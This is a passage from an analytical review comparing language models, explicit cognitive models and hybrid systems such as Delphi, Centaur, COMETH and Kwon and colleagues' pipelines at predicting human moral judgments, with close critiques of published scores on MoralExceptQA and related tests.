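Delphi also makes mistakes that people rarely make, and rules could improve prediction in these cases. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a difficult query. People easily see that creating jobs does not justify genocide, but the sentence is unlike nearly everything in the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi that breaks a sentence into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten general rules such as "do not kill". It then looks for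 the final judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions among these verdicts.

The rules made this version 3.7% more accurate on extreme queries that members of the public had typed into Delphi's online demonstration, but 2.0% less accurate on the ordinary cases in the Norm Bank. That is a reasonable trade for anyone who mainly cares about novel cases, though the gain is small and comes from queries that people had written to trick Delphi.

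### High correlations and repeated scores

General-purpose language models can also predict moral judgments without special training. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes the best-known early result, by Dillion and colleagues in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychological studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, and the agreement held across ages and genders. Dillion and colleagues suggested that such models could help researchers test hypotheses and scenarios before recruiting participants.

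The result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the scenarios came from published work that may have been in its training data. The scenarios also ranged from mild to grave offenses, so a model can achieve a high correlation by getting the broad order right, even if it cannot tell similar cases apart.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found this weakness in the study described earlier, in which two OpenAI models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of 60 situations. According to Ohio State University, people's average ratings took 57 different values across the 60 situations, while one model used 16 scores and the other only nine, or about one score for every seven situations.

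A defender of language models can reply that some of these errors are easy to fix. The models rated good actions too favorably and bad ones too harshly, so a researcher could collect human ratings for a few situations and use them to shrink a model's scores toward the middle. But no such correction can separate two situations that got the same score. For that, the researcher would need finer output, such as the average of many answers or the probability the model assigns to each point on the scale. It is an open question whether these finer differences would match those in human ratings.

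*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found a similar mix of errors. The original Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Researchers measure a preference as the difference between how often people spare one kind of character and how often they spare the other. People's preference for humans over animals is 0.6, which means they spare the humans about 80% of the time. For versions of GPT-4 it was above 0.9, or more than 95% of the time. The models also exaggerated people's preference for sparing those who obey the law (0.6 compared with 0.3) and for sparing women (0.4 compared with 0.1). A researcher could correct these exaggerations by scaling the preferences down, since their direction is right. But scaling would not correct the error on physical fitness, where people favored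 the fit and GPT-4 slightly favored the overweight.

### Centaur, a model of human behavior in general

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduce Centaur, an attempt to build one model that predicts human behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the transcripts. They kept the original model fixed and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the total.

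Binz and colleagues scored the models by negative log-likelihood, which is cross-entropy applied to individual choices, so lower is again better. On data from held-out participants, Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without fine-tuning 0.58, and a collection of existing cognitive models 0.56. A score of 0.44 means that a model typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice the participant made, and a score of 0.56 means 57%.

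The tests on unfamiliar experiments matter more here. One changed the story of a learning task from spaceships to magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the cognitive model (lower is better). Another gave participants three options instead of two. Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. Binz and colleagues had fitted that cognitive model to the two-option version, so its poor score shows how badly an explicit model can do when researchers apply its parameters to a task with a new structure.

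Centaur's tests outside its training data included moral decisions from only one experiment, the Moral Machine. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted people's choices well there, while smaller models and models without the fine-tuning did not do so consistently across this and five other experiments. They did not compare it with any cognitive model on the moral choices. The 14 cognitive and statistical models used elsewhere in the paper cover tasks such as gambling, learning from rewards and waiting for delayed payments. None is a model of moral judgment, so we cannot infer from Centaur's success over cognitive models how it would do against virtual bargaining or universalization.

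The Moral Machine is also a weak test of novelty for a language model. It was absent from the fine-tuning data, but its results were published in 2018, and the text Meta first trained Llama on may well have included accounts of them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues more generally that one cannot interpret a fine-tuned model's performance without carefully examining its training data.

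Centaur is normally given everything a participant has done so far in the experiment, so it can pick up that person's habits. In the preprint *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) also had the model predict each response separately in two experiments, one on gambles and one on delayed payments. Its advantage disappeared, and it did about as well as the cognitive models. This test is the better guide to whether Centaur would improve on cognitive models in predicting how strangers will judge a new moral vignette, because there would be no earlier choices to give it.

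### Prediction without a theory

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, accept that the collection of transcribed experiments is valuable but deny that Centaur brings us closer to a theory of the mind. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* summarizes their objections: Centaur has not been given difficult tests, it lacks the limits of human cognition and so can behave in ways no person would, and it is unclear how to extract a theory from it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the underlying network is an unconstrained mapping from inputs to outputs, which could have learned irrational behavior just as well. A model's fit to human data is poor evidence about how people think if the model could have fitted almost anything.

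Binz and colleagues checked whether Centaur predicts behavior that isn't human. In economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. Human participants had also found the agent harder to predict. This suggests that Centaur, as trained, predicts others' behavior in a human-like way. But the result doesn't answer the objection, which concerns what the same network would have learned from different data.

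Binz and colleagues have a better reply to the complaint about extracting a theory, because they used Centaur to improve an explicit model. Participants in one experiment chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers gave the transcripts to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this hypothesis fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

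They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies brought the score to 71.7, level with Centaur, and every step of the new model was readable. Centaur's predictions showed the researchers which of their formula's errors were avoidable, though Centaur itself supplied no theory. The same method could reveal missing quantities in a model of line-cutting or property damage, provided the language model predicts those judgments well.

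*Not Even Wrong* also questions whether people given only the transcripts would behave as they did in the original experiments. In one experiment, 463 people had to respond to some signals and hold back at others, whereas Centaur's input is a written account of that task. Moral vignettes largely avoid this problem because participants and language models can read exactly the same text, so in this respect moral judgment is better suited to language models than much of psychology is.

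### A proof that learning must fall short somewhere

A 2024 mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues provides a more general argument against learned models. As *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* summarizes it, no feasible amount of computation is enough to find, from observations of behavior alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. Developers trained language models on such observations with a feasible amount of computation, so there must be inputs to which the models do not respond as people would.

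The argument assumes that the learner has only observed behavior and a realistic amount of computation. It also requires the model to match people everywhere, which is a very high standard. The conclusion doesn't establish where the failures lie, how common or large they are, or whether any of them involve moral judgment. Results of this type usually concern the hardest version of a problem, and particular versions can be much easier. If people's moral judgments depend on a few quantities, as the explicit models suggest, they may be among the easier things to learn. The proof covers any model that researchers find from observations alone, so it doesn't favor explicit models.

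Language models fail on some cases, and nobody can say in advance which. Harding and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers would therefore have to check a model's answers against human data, in which case they might as well use the human data. This goes too far for familiar cases. If a model has accurately predicted people's judgments on two hundred vignettes about lines, it is reasonable to trust it on the next thousand. But for a rule that no one has studied, there are no human judgments to check the model against, so the objection holds until someone collects them.

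## The case for combining them: a language model reads the case and an explicit model judges it

Explicit models cannot read, so someone has to supply their numerical inputs. A language model can read Hank's story without help, but it computes its answer using billions of parameters, and nobody can identify the step where it weighed the damage to the neighbor's property against the money.

Asking the language model for its reasons does not solve this. Jin and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, answer "yes" or "no" to each vignette in MoralExceptQA and then explain its answer. The explanations always supported the answers, but we would expect that even if they did not describe how the model reached them. In one vignette about the summer camp, rain has already ruined the art that the ban on cannonballing is meant to protect, and the acceptance share was 70%. InstructGPT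 answered "no" and explained that the child was still breaking the rule. A researcher trying to correct this error could not tell whether the model had missed the rule's purpose or had given it no weight.

A hybrid model makes such errors easier to trace, because a researcher can check whether a quantity or the formula was wrong. Existing proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to the language model.

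### Questions before the verdict

The prompt that Jin and colleagues call MoralCoT, short for "moral chain of thought", leaves the most. The language model still gives the verdict, but only after it has answered six other questions:

1. Does the action violate a rule?
2. What is the reason for the rule?
3. Who is affected?
4. Who will be worse off, and by how much?
5. Who will be better off, and by how much?
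6. Do the benefits of breaking the rule outweigh the costs?
7. Taking all of this into account, was the action OK?

At each step the model receives the vignette and all the earlier questions and answers. The order of the questions comes from contractualist theories of how people handle exceptions to rules. In these theories, people consider what the rule is for, then whether breaking it in this case would defeat that purpose, and then what else is at stake.

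MoralCoT's questions cover the relevant considerations but do not set their weights, and the final answer need not follow from the earlier ones. A model could write that the benefits outweigh the harms and still answer "no". Readers can therefore see the intermediate answers but cannot check how the model got from them to its final answer.

The intermediate answers can also be wrong. Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT multiple-choice versions of some of the questions and compared its answers with people's. It matched people on 54% of questions about harm to others and 50% of those about benefits, about twice the rate of random guessing. On whether the action served the rule's purpose, which the theory considers first, it matched them on 40%, compared with 37% for guessing. MoralCoT still improved InstructGPT's predictions, although Kwon and colleagues later found that it made GPT-4's worse.

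Such prompts did better in more recent work. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models on four sets of moral questions. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised average accuracy in every family of models. The prompts that helped most either told the model to reason from first principles or combined a psychologist's list of universal values with care ethics, which emphasizes empathy and duties within relationships. Small and medium-sized models gained more than large ones. But the models chose between two options, such as "support" and "oppose", so these results don't show whether the prompts would help predict how many people accept an action.

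### Three ways to share the work

In all three of Kwon and colleagues' pipelines, GPT-4 supplies numbers, and a simpler procedure computes the moral judgment from them.

One pipeline also lets GPT-4 choose the features. The researchers show it all the vignettes from one study and ask what information matters most for judging them. GPT-4's list for Hank's case included whether anyone was threatening his son. GPT-4 then picks an answer format for each feature: yes or no, a scale from −50 to 50, or an ordinary number. It fills in the values, such as 0 for "no threat", in a separate conversation for each vignette. Finally, the researchers fit a linear regression to people's judgments. The regression multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results.

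Another pipeline takes its features from the original psychological studies. For the pool rule, the features are whether the children in the art tent will be distracted, whether the art will be ruined, how much the jump helped someone else, and how much the child needed to jump. GPT-4 answers in the same format as the human participants. For example, it chooses among "definitely no", "maybe no", "maybe yes" and "definitely yes", which a program converts to the numbers 1 to 4. A regression again computes the judgment.

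The remaining pipeline uses the same features and values but passes them to the published explicit model instead of a regression. Hank's case goes to the bargaining formula, the lines go to the network that Awad and colleagues built, and the pool rule still goes to a regression.

With MoralCoT and the version that uses people's own feature values, this makes five arrangements to compare:

| Method | Who picks the features | Who supplies the values | What computes the judgment |
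|---|---|---|---|
| MoralCoT | Researchers, through their questions | Language model | Language model |
| GPT-4's own features | Language model | Language model | Regression |
| Psychologists' features | Researchers | Language model | Regression |
| Psychologists' features and formula | Researchers | Language model | Explicit model |
| People's ratings and formula | Researchers | People | Explicit model |

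Each of the last three rows differs from the one above it in a single respect, so comparing them shows which part of a hybrid matters. The three pipelines with GPT-4 scored almost the same, so GPT-4's list of features was about as useful as the psychologists', and replacing the regression with a theory made little difference on these vignettes. Replacing GPT-4's values with people's own did improve the predictions, so the weak point in this test was estimating the quantities rather than choosing or combining them.

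The pipelines would have less data for an unfamiliar rule. GPT-4 selected its features after processing every vignette in a study, and the regressions learned their weights from people's judgments in the same study. For the first known case under a new rule, there would be no other vignettes under that rule and no judgments of them to learn from.

### From Hank's windows to a predicted share

In one vignette, a stranger gives Hank $1,000 to break all the windows in his neighbor's house. In the pipeline that uses the explicit model, GPT-4 gets the payment from the text, but it has to estimate the cost of reversing the damage from what it has learned about windows. It might estimate $5,000.

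The rest is arithmetic. Kwon and colleagues don't print the values of β and γ, so this example uses the illustrative ones from earlier (β = 2 and γ = 0.05) and again raises dollar sums to the power of 0.25. The offer becomes 5.6 units and the cost 8.4. The difference, 5.6 − 2 × 8.4, is −11.2, and

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.05 × 11.2)) = 36%

A reader who finds 36% too high can check whether $5,000 is a reasonable price for a house's worth of windows, or whether β should be larger. But the result depends heavily on the estimate. Jin and colleagues report figures for a related quantity, the smallest payment for which Hank would let the stranger break his own windows. Putting those into the same formula gives very different shares:

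| Source of the estimate | Amount | In units | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented repair bill | $5,000 | 8.4 | 36% |
| People's average | $47,200 | 14.7 | 23% |
| InstructGPT | $1,000,000 | 31.6 | 5% |

InstructGPT's estimates were often far from people's. It estimated the payment for painting Hank's mailbox at $1, whereas people's average was $800. It estimated $1 million both for painting his house blue and for demolishing it, whereas people thought the demolition should cost more than fifty times as much as the painting.

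People's figures also include more than repairs. On average, they thought Hank would want about $10 million to have dog dirt smeared on his front steps, which could be cleaned with a bucket of water. A few enormous answers can inflate such an average, but people were evidently counting the insult as well. Kwon and colleagues' formula uses only the cost of repair. Its multiplier β can't fully correct for the omission, because it raises every repair cost by the same factor, while the insult is a much larger part of the harm for the steps than for the windows.

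### Estimates that are too accurate

GPT-4 made the opposite mistake from InstructGPT. Kwon and colleagues compared its estimates with people's in the two cases where they could establish a correct answer. For property damage, GPT-4's estimates closely tracked the true cost of repair, while people's were often too high. (If the human figures came from the 2018 study of Hank's case, this comparison is unfair to people, because participants in that study estimated the payment an owner would demand.)

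The fishing case is clearer. Participants read how many powerful hooks the lake could withstand, so the story determined how well off everyone would be with a given number of users. GPT-4's ratings followed the story exactly. People's ratings began to fall before the number of users reached the lake's limit.

In the earlier example of a lake that can withstand ten hooks, eight people were interested and the predicted share was 73%, because eight hooks would do no harm. Suppose people feel that eight is uncomfortably close to ten and rate the outcome at −15. With the same parameters, the exponent is 0.05 × 15 − 1 = −0.25, and the predicted share falls to 56%. If people judge John by the outcome they imagine, 56% is the better prediction, even though −15 is a less accurate rating of the actual outcome.

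In the experiment, the error was about twice as large with GPT-4's values as with people's. The explicit model describes how people get from perceived consequences to a judgment, so its inputs have to be the consequences as people perceive them. Nobody knows exactly why people's ratings fall early, but people may leave a margin for safety or doubt that a lake has such a sharp limit. Kwon and colleagues conclude that researchers need to study how people represent these quantities.

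More accurate language models will not solve this problem. A researcher could ask the model to estimate how a typical reader would rate the outcome, or collect human ratings for some cases and use them to adjust the model's ratings. Researchers would need human data to confirm that either remedy works.

### COMETH

The hybrids described so far start from a theory or a list of features. COMETH, the system presented in *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), starts from people's judgments. It first groups scenarios that people judge alike, then looks for features that distinguish the groups.

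Morlat and colleagues wrote 300 scenarios with help from GPT-4, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone, and lying for self-interest. Each of the 101 participants, mostly French and Spanish, judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario received only about 17 judgments.

One of their examples is a farmer who shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night. A language model first reduces the scenario to its core action, and the system puts it with other killings. It then compares the judgments of this scenario, R, with the average judgments in each existing group, C, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

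D = Σ R(r) × ln[R(r) / C(r)]

The sum runs over the three possible answers. For the farmer, 17.6% of participants chose "blame", 23.5% "neutral" and 58.8% "support". In the closest group, the averages are 8.1%, 33.2% and 58.7%. The divergence is 0.056, which is below the limit of 0.12, so the farmer joins that group. If the divergence had been above the limit for every group, he would have started a new one. The system also merges groups that become too similar.

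A language model next receives the groups and lists five features for each, in neutral terms such as "late at night". It marks every feature as present or absent in every scenario. COMETH then learns a weight for each feature to predict which group a scenario belongs to. It predicts the most common judgment in the group with the highest score. The farmer's scores for the five groups were 1.02, 0.74, 0.44, −0.27 and −1.69. COMETH converts these into probabilities, which gives the correct group 38% and the runner-up 28%.

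These steps are easy to inspect, so readers can see where a label is ambiguous. For example, "armed attacker" is marked as present, although nothing in the scenario suggests that the stranger has a weapon. The language model may have applied the label to the farmer.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH agreed with the majority judgment on about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for the same language models prompted directly. Their appendix seems to contradict the 30% figure. It lists 44 to 46% agreement for direct prompting with Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest of the three models, and the average over all three is 44%.

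The appendix's average for direct prompting appears to be higher than the main text's because the appendix counts unusable answers as correct. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave none of the three permitted answers on any of the 50 euthanasia scenarios, yet the appendix lists its agreement with people on those scenarios as 100%. Subtracting the unusable answers from the totals lowers the average to about 30%, the figure in the main text.

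The 30% thus combines two kinds of failure. Llama's answers were unusable about a third of the time, which says little about its ability to predict moral judgments. Qwen always answered in the required form, so it allows a cleaner comparison. Averaged over the prompts, its results were:

| Action | Qwen prompted directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
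| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

With Qwen, COMETH scored 14 points higher than direct prompting, well short of double, and did worse on three of the six actions. On the two kinds of lying, COMETH did about as well as random guessing among three answers.

COMETH also had an advantage over the directly prompted models because it learned from the participants' judgments. Without the learned weights, its agreement fell to about 27%. A language model that is consistently too strict about euthanasia, for example, could improve a great deal after seeing a few human answers. A fairer test would have given the directly prompted models some examples, or compared COMETH with a rule that always predicts the most common judgment for each action.

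The test scenarios were not very novel either. Each round held back two of the 50 scenarios about an action and trained the weights on the other 48, so COMETH never had to predict judgments about an action it had not seen. The groups and features also appear to come from all 50 scenarios, including the ones held back. Some features for stealing are as narrow as "toys from peers" and "snacks from cafeteria", and a feature that fits only one or two scenarios can reveal their group.

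All three language models were small or medium-sized open models (the other two were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), so we cannot tell from the results whether COMETH would improve on the strongest models available, then or now. The results do show that the choice of features matters. When Morlat and colleagues used features they had written themselves, the average was again 59%, but agreement on illegal protest rose to 94% and agreement on killing to protect fell to 44%.

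### Scoring words without a language model

A system may not need a language model to detect that a topic is morally charged. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral association graph*, use a word-association game in which people see a word and respond with the first words that come to mind. The moral score of a word c is the proportion of responses that appear in a dictionary of 1,705 moral words:

MAG(c) = (number of responses to c that are moral words) / (number of all responses to c)

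If people gave 100 responses to "cigarette" and 20 of them were words like "bad" or "death", the score would be 0.20. The model has no parameters to fit. It did better than every language model in the comparison except GPT-4 at tracking how strongly people in four countries moralize topics in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

But the score measures how morally relevant a word is, not whether an action is acceptable. Cruelty and charity can both score high. Ramezani and Xu score a sentence by averaging the scores of its words, so a father who steals food from his child gets the same score as a child who steals food from his father. The model's scores tracked which Reddit posts were about moral matters better than GPT-4 did, but they don't indicate whether Hank should break the windows. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text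 corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to historical texts to trace how concepts acquire moral meaning over time.

### Cases that nobody has modeled

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that most moral cases have no explicit model. Even with a large collection of models, someone would have to decide which one applies to a new case. Researchers have recently proposed two ways around this problem.

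One approach is to write a single explicit model general enough for any case. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) represents a moral decision as a set of conflicting arguments. Each argument rests on one reason, made up of a fact, a value that the fact promotes or violates, and the person affected. A reason counts only if the effect on the value is large enough to matter to that person. The arguments for and against the action attack one another, and the outcome depends on which are stronger. The number of reasons on each side does not matter, because this form of contractualism does not add up different people's complaints.

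Marcos-Vidal and colleagues illustrate the framework with an example set in a home but do not test it on human judgments. The framework does not add up complaints, which could be a weakness in a model of those judgments, since someone who diverts a trolley because five deaths are worse than one is adding them up. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) proposes a different general model for the explicit part of a hybrid, based on the theory that people understand wrongdoing as one party harming another.

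The other way is to have the language model write the explicit model. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a system that writes a model for each new situation, though not for moral judgment. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) discusses a method in which a language model writes cognitive models as short computer programs and revises them based on how well they predict people's behavior.

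If this were applied to moral judgment, researchers would not have to work out a formula for every rule. But as *Toward an automated science of the mind* points out, an automated search can produce different programs that predict the same behavior. Those programs could make different predictions about cases that nobody has tested, as the two published equations for Hank's case do.

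## Which predicts people better when a rule should be broken

Most of the direct evidence comes from MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 vignettes on which researchers have compared language models, hybrids and explicit models. Jin and colleagues built it from studies of three rules. In 66 vignettes someone wants to cut in line, in 54 a stranger asks Hank to damage his neighbor's property, and in 28 a child wants to cannonball into the pool at a summer camp. Waiting in line is a local custom, and respect for property is common to many cultures. The researchers invented the pool rule, so participants had to work out its exceptions for themselves.

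Most collections of moral questions, such as the one behind Delphi, cover as many topics as possible. MoralExceptQA keeps the situation fixed and changes a detail. For example, in one version a girl in a classroom snack line has dropped her snack on the ground, and in another a boy has thrown his there on purpose. A model that only recognizes the topic will give the same answer for both children.

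To calculate accuracy and F1, Jin and colleagues reduced people's judgments of each vignette to "yes" or "no". People favored breaking the rule in half of the line and pool vignettes but in only 11 of the 54 property vignettes, so a model that always sides with property owners will have high accuracy on that part of the test.

### The pool study

In August 2020, 149 US residents on Amazon's crowd-work site read about a camp where children used to cannonball into the pool. Then the camp moved its art tent next to the water and banned cannonballs. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two reasons for the ban, either that the splashes had ruined the art or that the noise had distracted the children in the tent.

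Everyone then judged 14 situations, which makes 28 vignettes across the two versions. Some situations remove one reason for the rule but not the other. For example, one girl is so small that her cannonballs make a big splash but no loud sound, so they are a problem if the rule protects the art but not if it protects the children's concentration. In other situations, something else is at stake, such as when a bee is attacking a girl, a camper who can't swim is in the deep end, or a grandmother has come to camp just to see a cannonball.

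Participants chose among four answers, which Jin and colleagues converted to numbers: 1 for "definitely OK", 0.75 for "maybe OK", 0.5 for "maybe not OK" and 0.25 for "definitely not OK". The pool figures, including the 70% for the child who cannonballs after rain has ruined the art, are therefore average ratings, not the percentage of participants who said the act was OK. The lowest possible rating is 25%, so the small girl's splash, at 31.67%, was close to the minimum.

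This conversion causes two problems. A model that gives a firm "no" has an error of at least 0.25 on every pool vignette, even if all participants said "definitely not OK". And if the cutoff between "yes" and "no" is 0.5, a vignette can count as a "yes" even when most people leaned toward "no". For example, if 60% answered "maybe not OK" and 40% "maybe OK", the average would be 0.6.

### The first scores

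The language models of 2022 did badly. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100, overall and for each rule.

| Predictor | All vignettes | Lines | Property | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 45.99 | 33.33 | 70.60 | 33.33 |
| Random guessing | 49.37 | 44.88 | 57.55 | 48.36 |
| InstructGPT, prompted directly | 53.94 | 42.40 | 70.00 | 50.48 |
| Delphi++ | 58.27 | 36.61 | 70.60 | 40.81 |
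| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.47 | 62.10 | 70.68 | 54.04 |

Delphi++, a version of Delphi trained on 200,000 additional situations from its online demonstration, came second. But it answered "no" to all 54 property vignettes and all but one of the line vignettes, and "yes" to all but one of the pool vignettes. It hardly distinguished between cases under the same rule, the ability the test set was designed to measure.

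MoralCoT, a prompt that has the model answer a series of questions before giving its verdict, beat Delphi++ by 6.2 points. Nearly all of its advantage over direct prompting came from the vignettes about waiting in line. On the property vignettes it did no better than always answering "no", and on those about an invented rule it beat random guessing by less than six points. These results weakly support the idea that questions drawn from a theory help a model with unfamiliar rules.

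InstructGPT's answers to Jin and colleagues' questions about the rule's purpose were barely better than guessing on average, but their accuracy varied greatly between settings. They matched people's on 83% of the questions about deli, bathroom and airport lines, 50% of those about the pool and 7% of those about the snack line, where guessing would have matched 36%. The poor average was therefore partly due to the snack question ("Has this person already waited the appropriate amount of time?"). A score so far below chance suggests that InstructGPT consistently interpreted this question differently from the participants.

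InstructGPT's explanations left out more. On average they omitted 38.51% of the people affected, and 79% of the explanations quoted the rule without mentioning what was unusual about the case. When a child went to the front of the snack line to bring the teacher a glass of water, InstructGPT explained only that she was breaking the rule. It mentioned neither the teacher, who would get the water, nor the other children, who might have to wait. In 7.43% of cases the explanation was factually wrong. One described a girl who cut in line to say thank you as disrespectful.

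A model from 2022 made these errors. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that newer models, including smaller and cheaper ones, based their judgments of whether someone had broken a rule on the rule's purpose as well as its text.

### GPT-4 closes most of the gap

Two years later Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-4 and their three hybrids on the same set.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
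|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted directly | 83.18 | 84.29% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 67.01 | 72.13% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 with automatic chain of thought | 77.09 | 79.57% | 0.33 |
| Hybrid: GPT-4's own features, regression | 83.58 | 83.33% | 0.10 |
| Hybrid: psychologists' features, regression | 84.34 | 84.13% | 0.10 |
| Hybrid: psychologists' features, explicit models | 84.34 | 84.13% | 0.11 |
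| People's estimates, explicit models | 88.27 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, Kwon and colleagues report that their hybrid method improved on the previous best F1 score by 20 points. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field, repeats the figure. The figure is correct, but the previous best was MoralCoT with InstructGPT, a much weaker language model than GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 directly raises F1 by 18.7 points over that baseline, and the hybrid method adds another 1.2.

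### Why MoralCoT helped InstructGPT and hurt GPT-4

MoralCoT raised InstructGPT's F1 by about 10 points and lowered GPT-4's by about 16. The kinds of errors each model made may help explain why. People favored breaking the rule in 58 vignettes and keeping it in 90, and with those counts, we can use a model's published accuracy and F1 to estimate how many errors of each kind it made.

| Method | Model too strict (of 58) | Model too lenient (of 90) |
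|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, prompted directly | 52 | 1 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 34 | 17 |
| GPT-4, prompted directly | 23 | about 0 |
| GPT-4 with automatic chain of thought | 30 | about 0 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 41 | about 0 |

InstructGPT answered "no" to almost everything. F1 is low for a model that almost never answers "yes", so any prompt that produced more "yes" answers was likely to improve its score. MoralCoT did this, but the total number of errors fell only from about 53 to 51. It wrongly answered "no" 18 fewer times and wrongly answered "yes" 16 more times.

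GPT-4 started from a better position, allowing about 35 of the 58 exceptions when asked directly and almost never allowing an action that people rejected. The questions then made it stricter. One possible reason is that MoralCoT's first questions are about whether the action violates a rule and what the rule is for, so the model writes out the case against the action before considering who benefits. This can't be the whole explanation, because the automatic version, in which GPT-4 presumably chose its own steps, also made it stricter, though by less.

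Another possible explanation is that people judge many of these cases by quick recognition, and that direct prompting reproduces their verdicts better than explicitly weighing harms does. Kwon and colleagues do not test either explanation. A simple experiment would be to ask MoralCoT's questions in a different order and see whether GPT-4 becomes more lenient.

### How much of the hybrids' lead is real

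The best hybrids lead GPT-4 by 1.16 points of F1, but that lead could disappear if the question were worded differently. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question directly in four wordings, and its F1 varied by 4.09 points around the average. GPT-4 is slightly ahead on accuracy, so asking it directly predicted the majority's side about as well as the hybrids did.

GPT-4 also seems to have been scored on more vignettes than the hybrids and the explicit models with people's estimates. Its accuracy of 84.29% fits 499 correct answers out of 592, which is 148 vignettes in four wordings. The accuracies of the hybrids fit 105 and 106 correct answers out of 126, and don't correspond to any whole number out of 148. The accuracy of the explicit models with people's estimates fits 111 out of 126. The main text contains no explanation for the difference of 22 vignettes. If those 22 were unusually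 hard or easy, leaving them out could change the scores by more than the difference between GPT-4 and the hybrids.

The hybrids lead by a large margin on mean absolute error, but Kwon and colleagues fitted the regressions to people's judgments, and the main text does not mention holding out any vignettes. If they held none out, the error measures how well the regressions describe the judgments they were fitted to.

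Testing a model on the same judgments used to fit it can make the model look much better than it is, especially with few vignettes. The regression for the pool rule has four features and 28 vignettes. Four columns of random numbers would, on average, account for about 15% of the variation in 28 judgments. The explicit models have a similar advantage even if nobody refitted them, because researchers developed the bargaining formula and the network for lines using many of the same human answers that are in MoralExceptQA.

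GPT-4's error also depends heavily on the form of its answers. Its cross-entropy of 3.92 shows that it was treated as nearly certain every time, with a probability of roughly one in a million for the answer it rejected. Such certainty increases the error when people disagree. If the "always no" baseline gave probabilities near one half, its error of 0.258 was people's average distance from an even split, which puts their average distance from the nearer extreme, 0 or 1, at 0.242.

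A model that predicted the majority correctly on all 148 vignettes, but with complete certainty, would therefore have an error of about 0.24. GPT-4's error of 0.29 is 0.05 higher than that, and also higher than the baseline's 0.258. Most of the gap between 0.29 and 0.10 thus comes from comparing firm answers with graded ones. The pool study's unusual scale adds at most 0.05 to the gap, even if GPT-4 answered "no" to all 28 pool vignettes.

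The size of the remaining error suggests that GPT-4 mostly went wrong where people were divided, with an average of about 65% on one side. Its errors were almost always too strict, so in most of these cases a modest majority accepted the exception. Such a consistent bias should be easy to reduce with a small amount of human data.

A fair test would give GPT-4 the same help as the hybrids. Researchers could use some of the vignettes to estimate what share of people typically accept an action when GPT-4's direct answer is "yes" and when it is "no", then use those two numbers to predict the rest. They could also put examples in the prompt, which Jin and colleagues tried with the earlier models but dropped because the results depended too much on the choice and order of examples. To test the hybrids on an unfamiliar rule, researchers would have to fit them to the vignettes about lines and property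 and then score them on those about the pool. They can't do this when each rule has its own regression.

The best result in the comparison, 88.27 with people's own estimates, needs similar caution. It amounts to five more correct vignettes out of 126 than the best hybrids. In the pool study, the same people judged whether the child could jump and, right after, estimated whether the art would get ruined. Someone who has said jumping is fine may then be inclined to say the art will be safe. That would make people's estimates predict their verdicts better than an independent group's estimates would.

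### The fishing test

The hybrid has a clearer advantage in Kwon and colleagues' second experiment, which uses the story of John and the powerful fishing hook that no rule forbids. The hybrid put GPT-4's estimates of the consequences into the universalization formula.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's estimates, universalization formula | 0.06 | 100% | 0.96 |
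| GPT-4's estimates, universalization formula | 0.13 | 100% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4, prompted directly | 0.44 | 50% | 0.66 |

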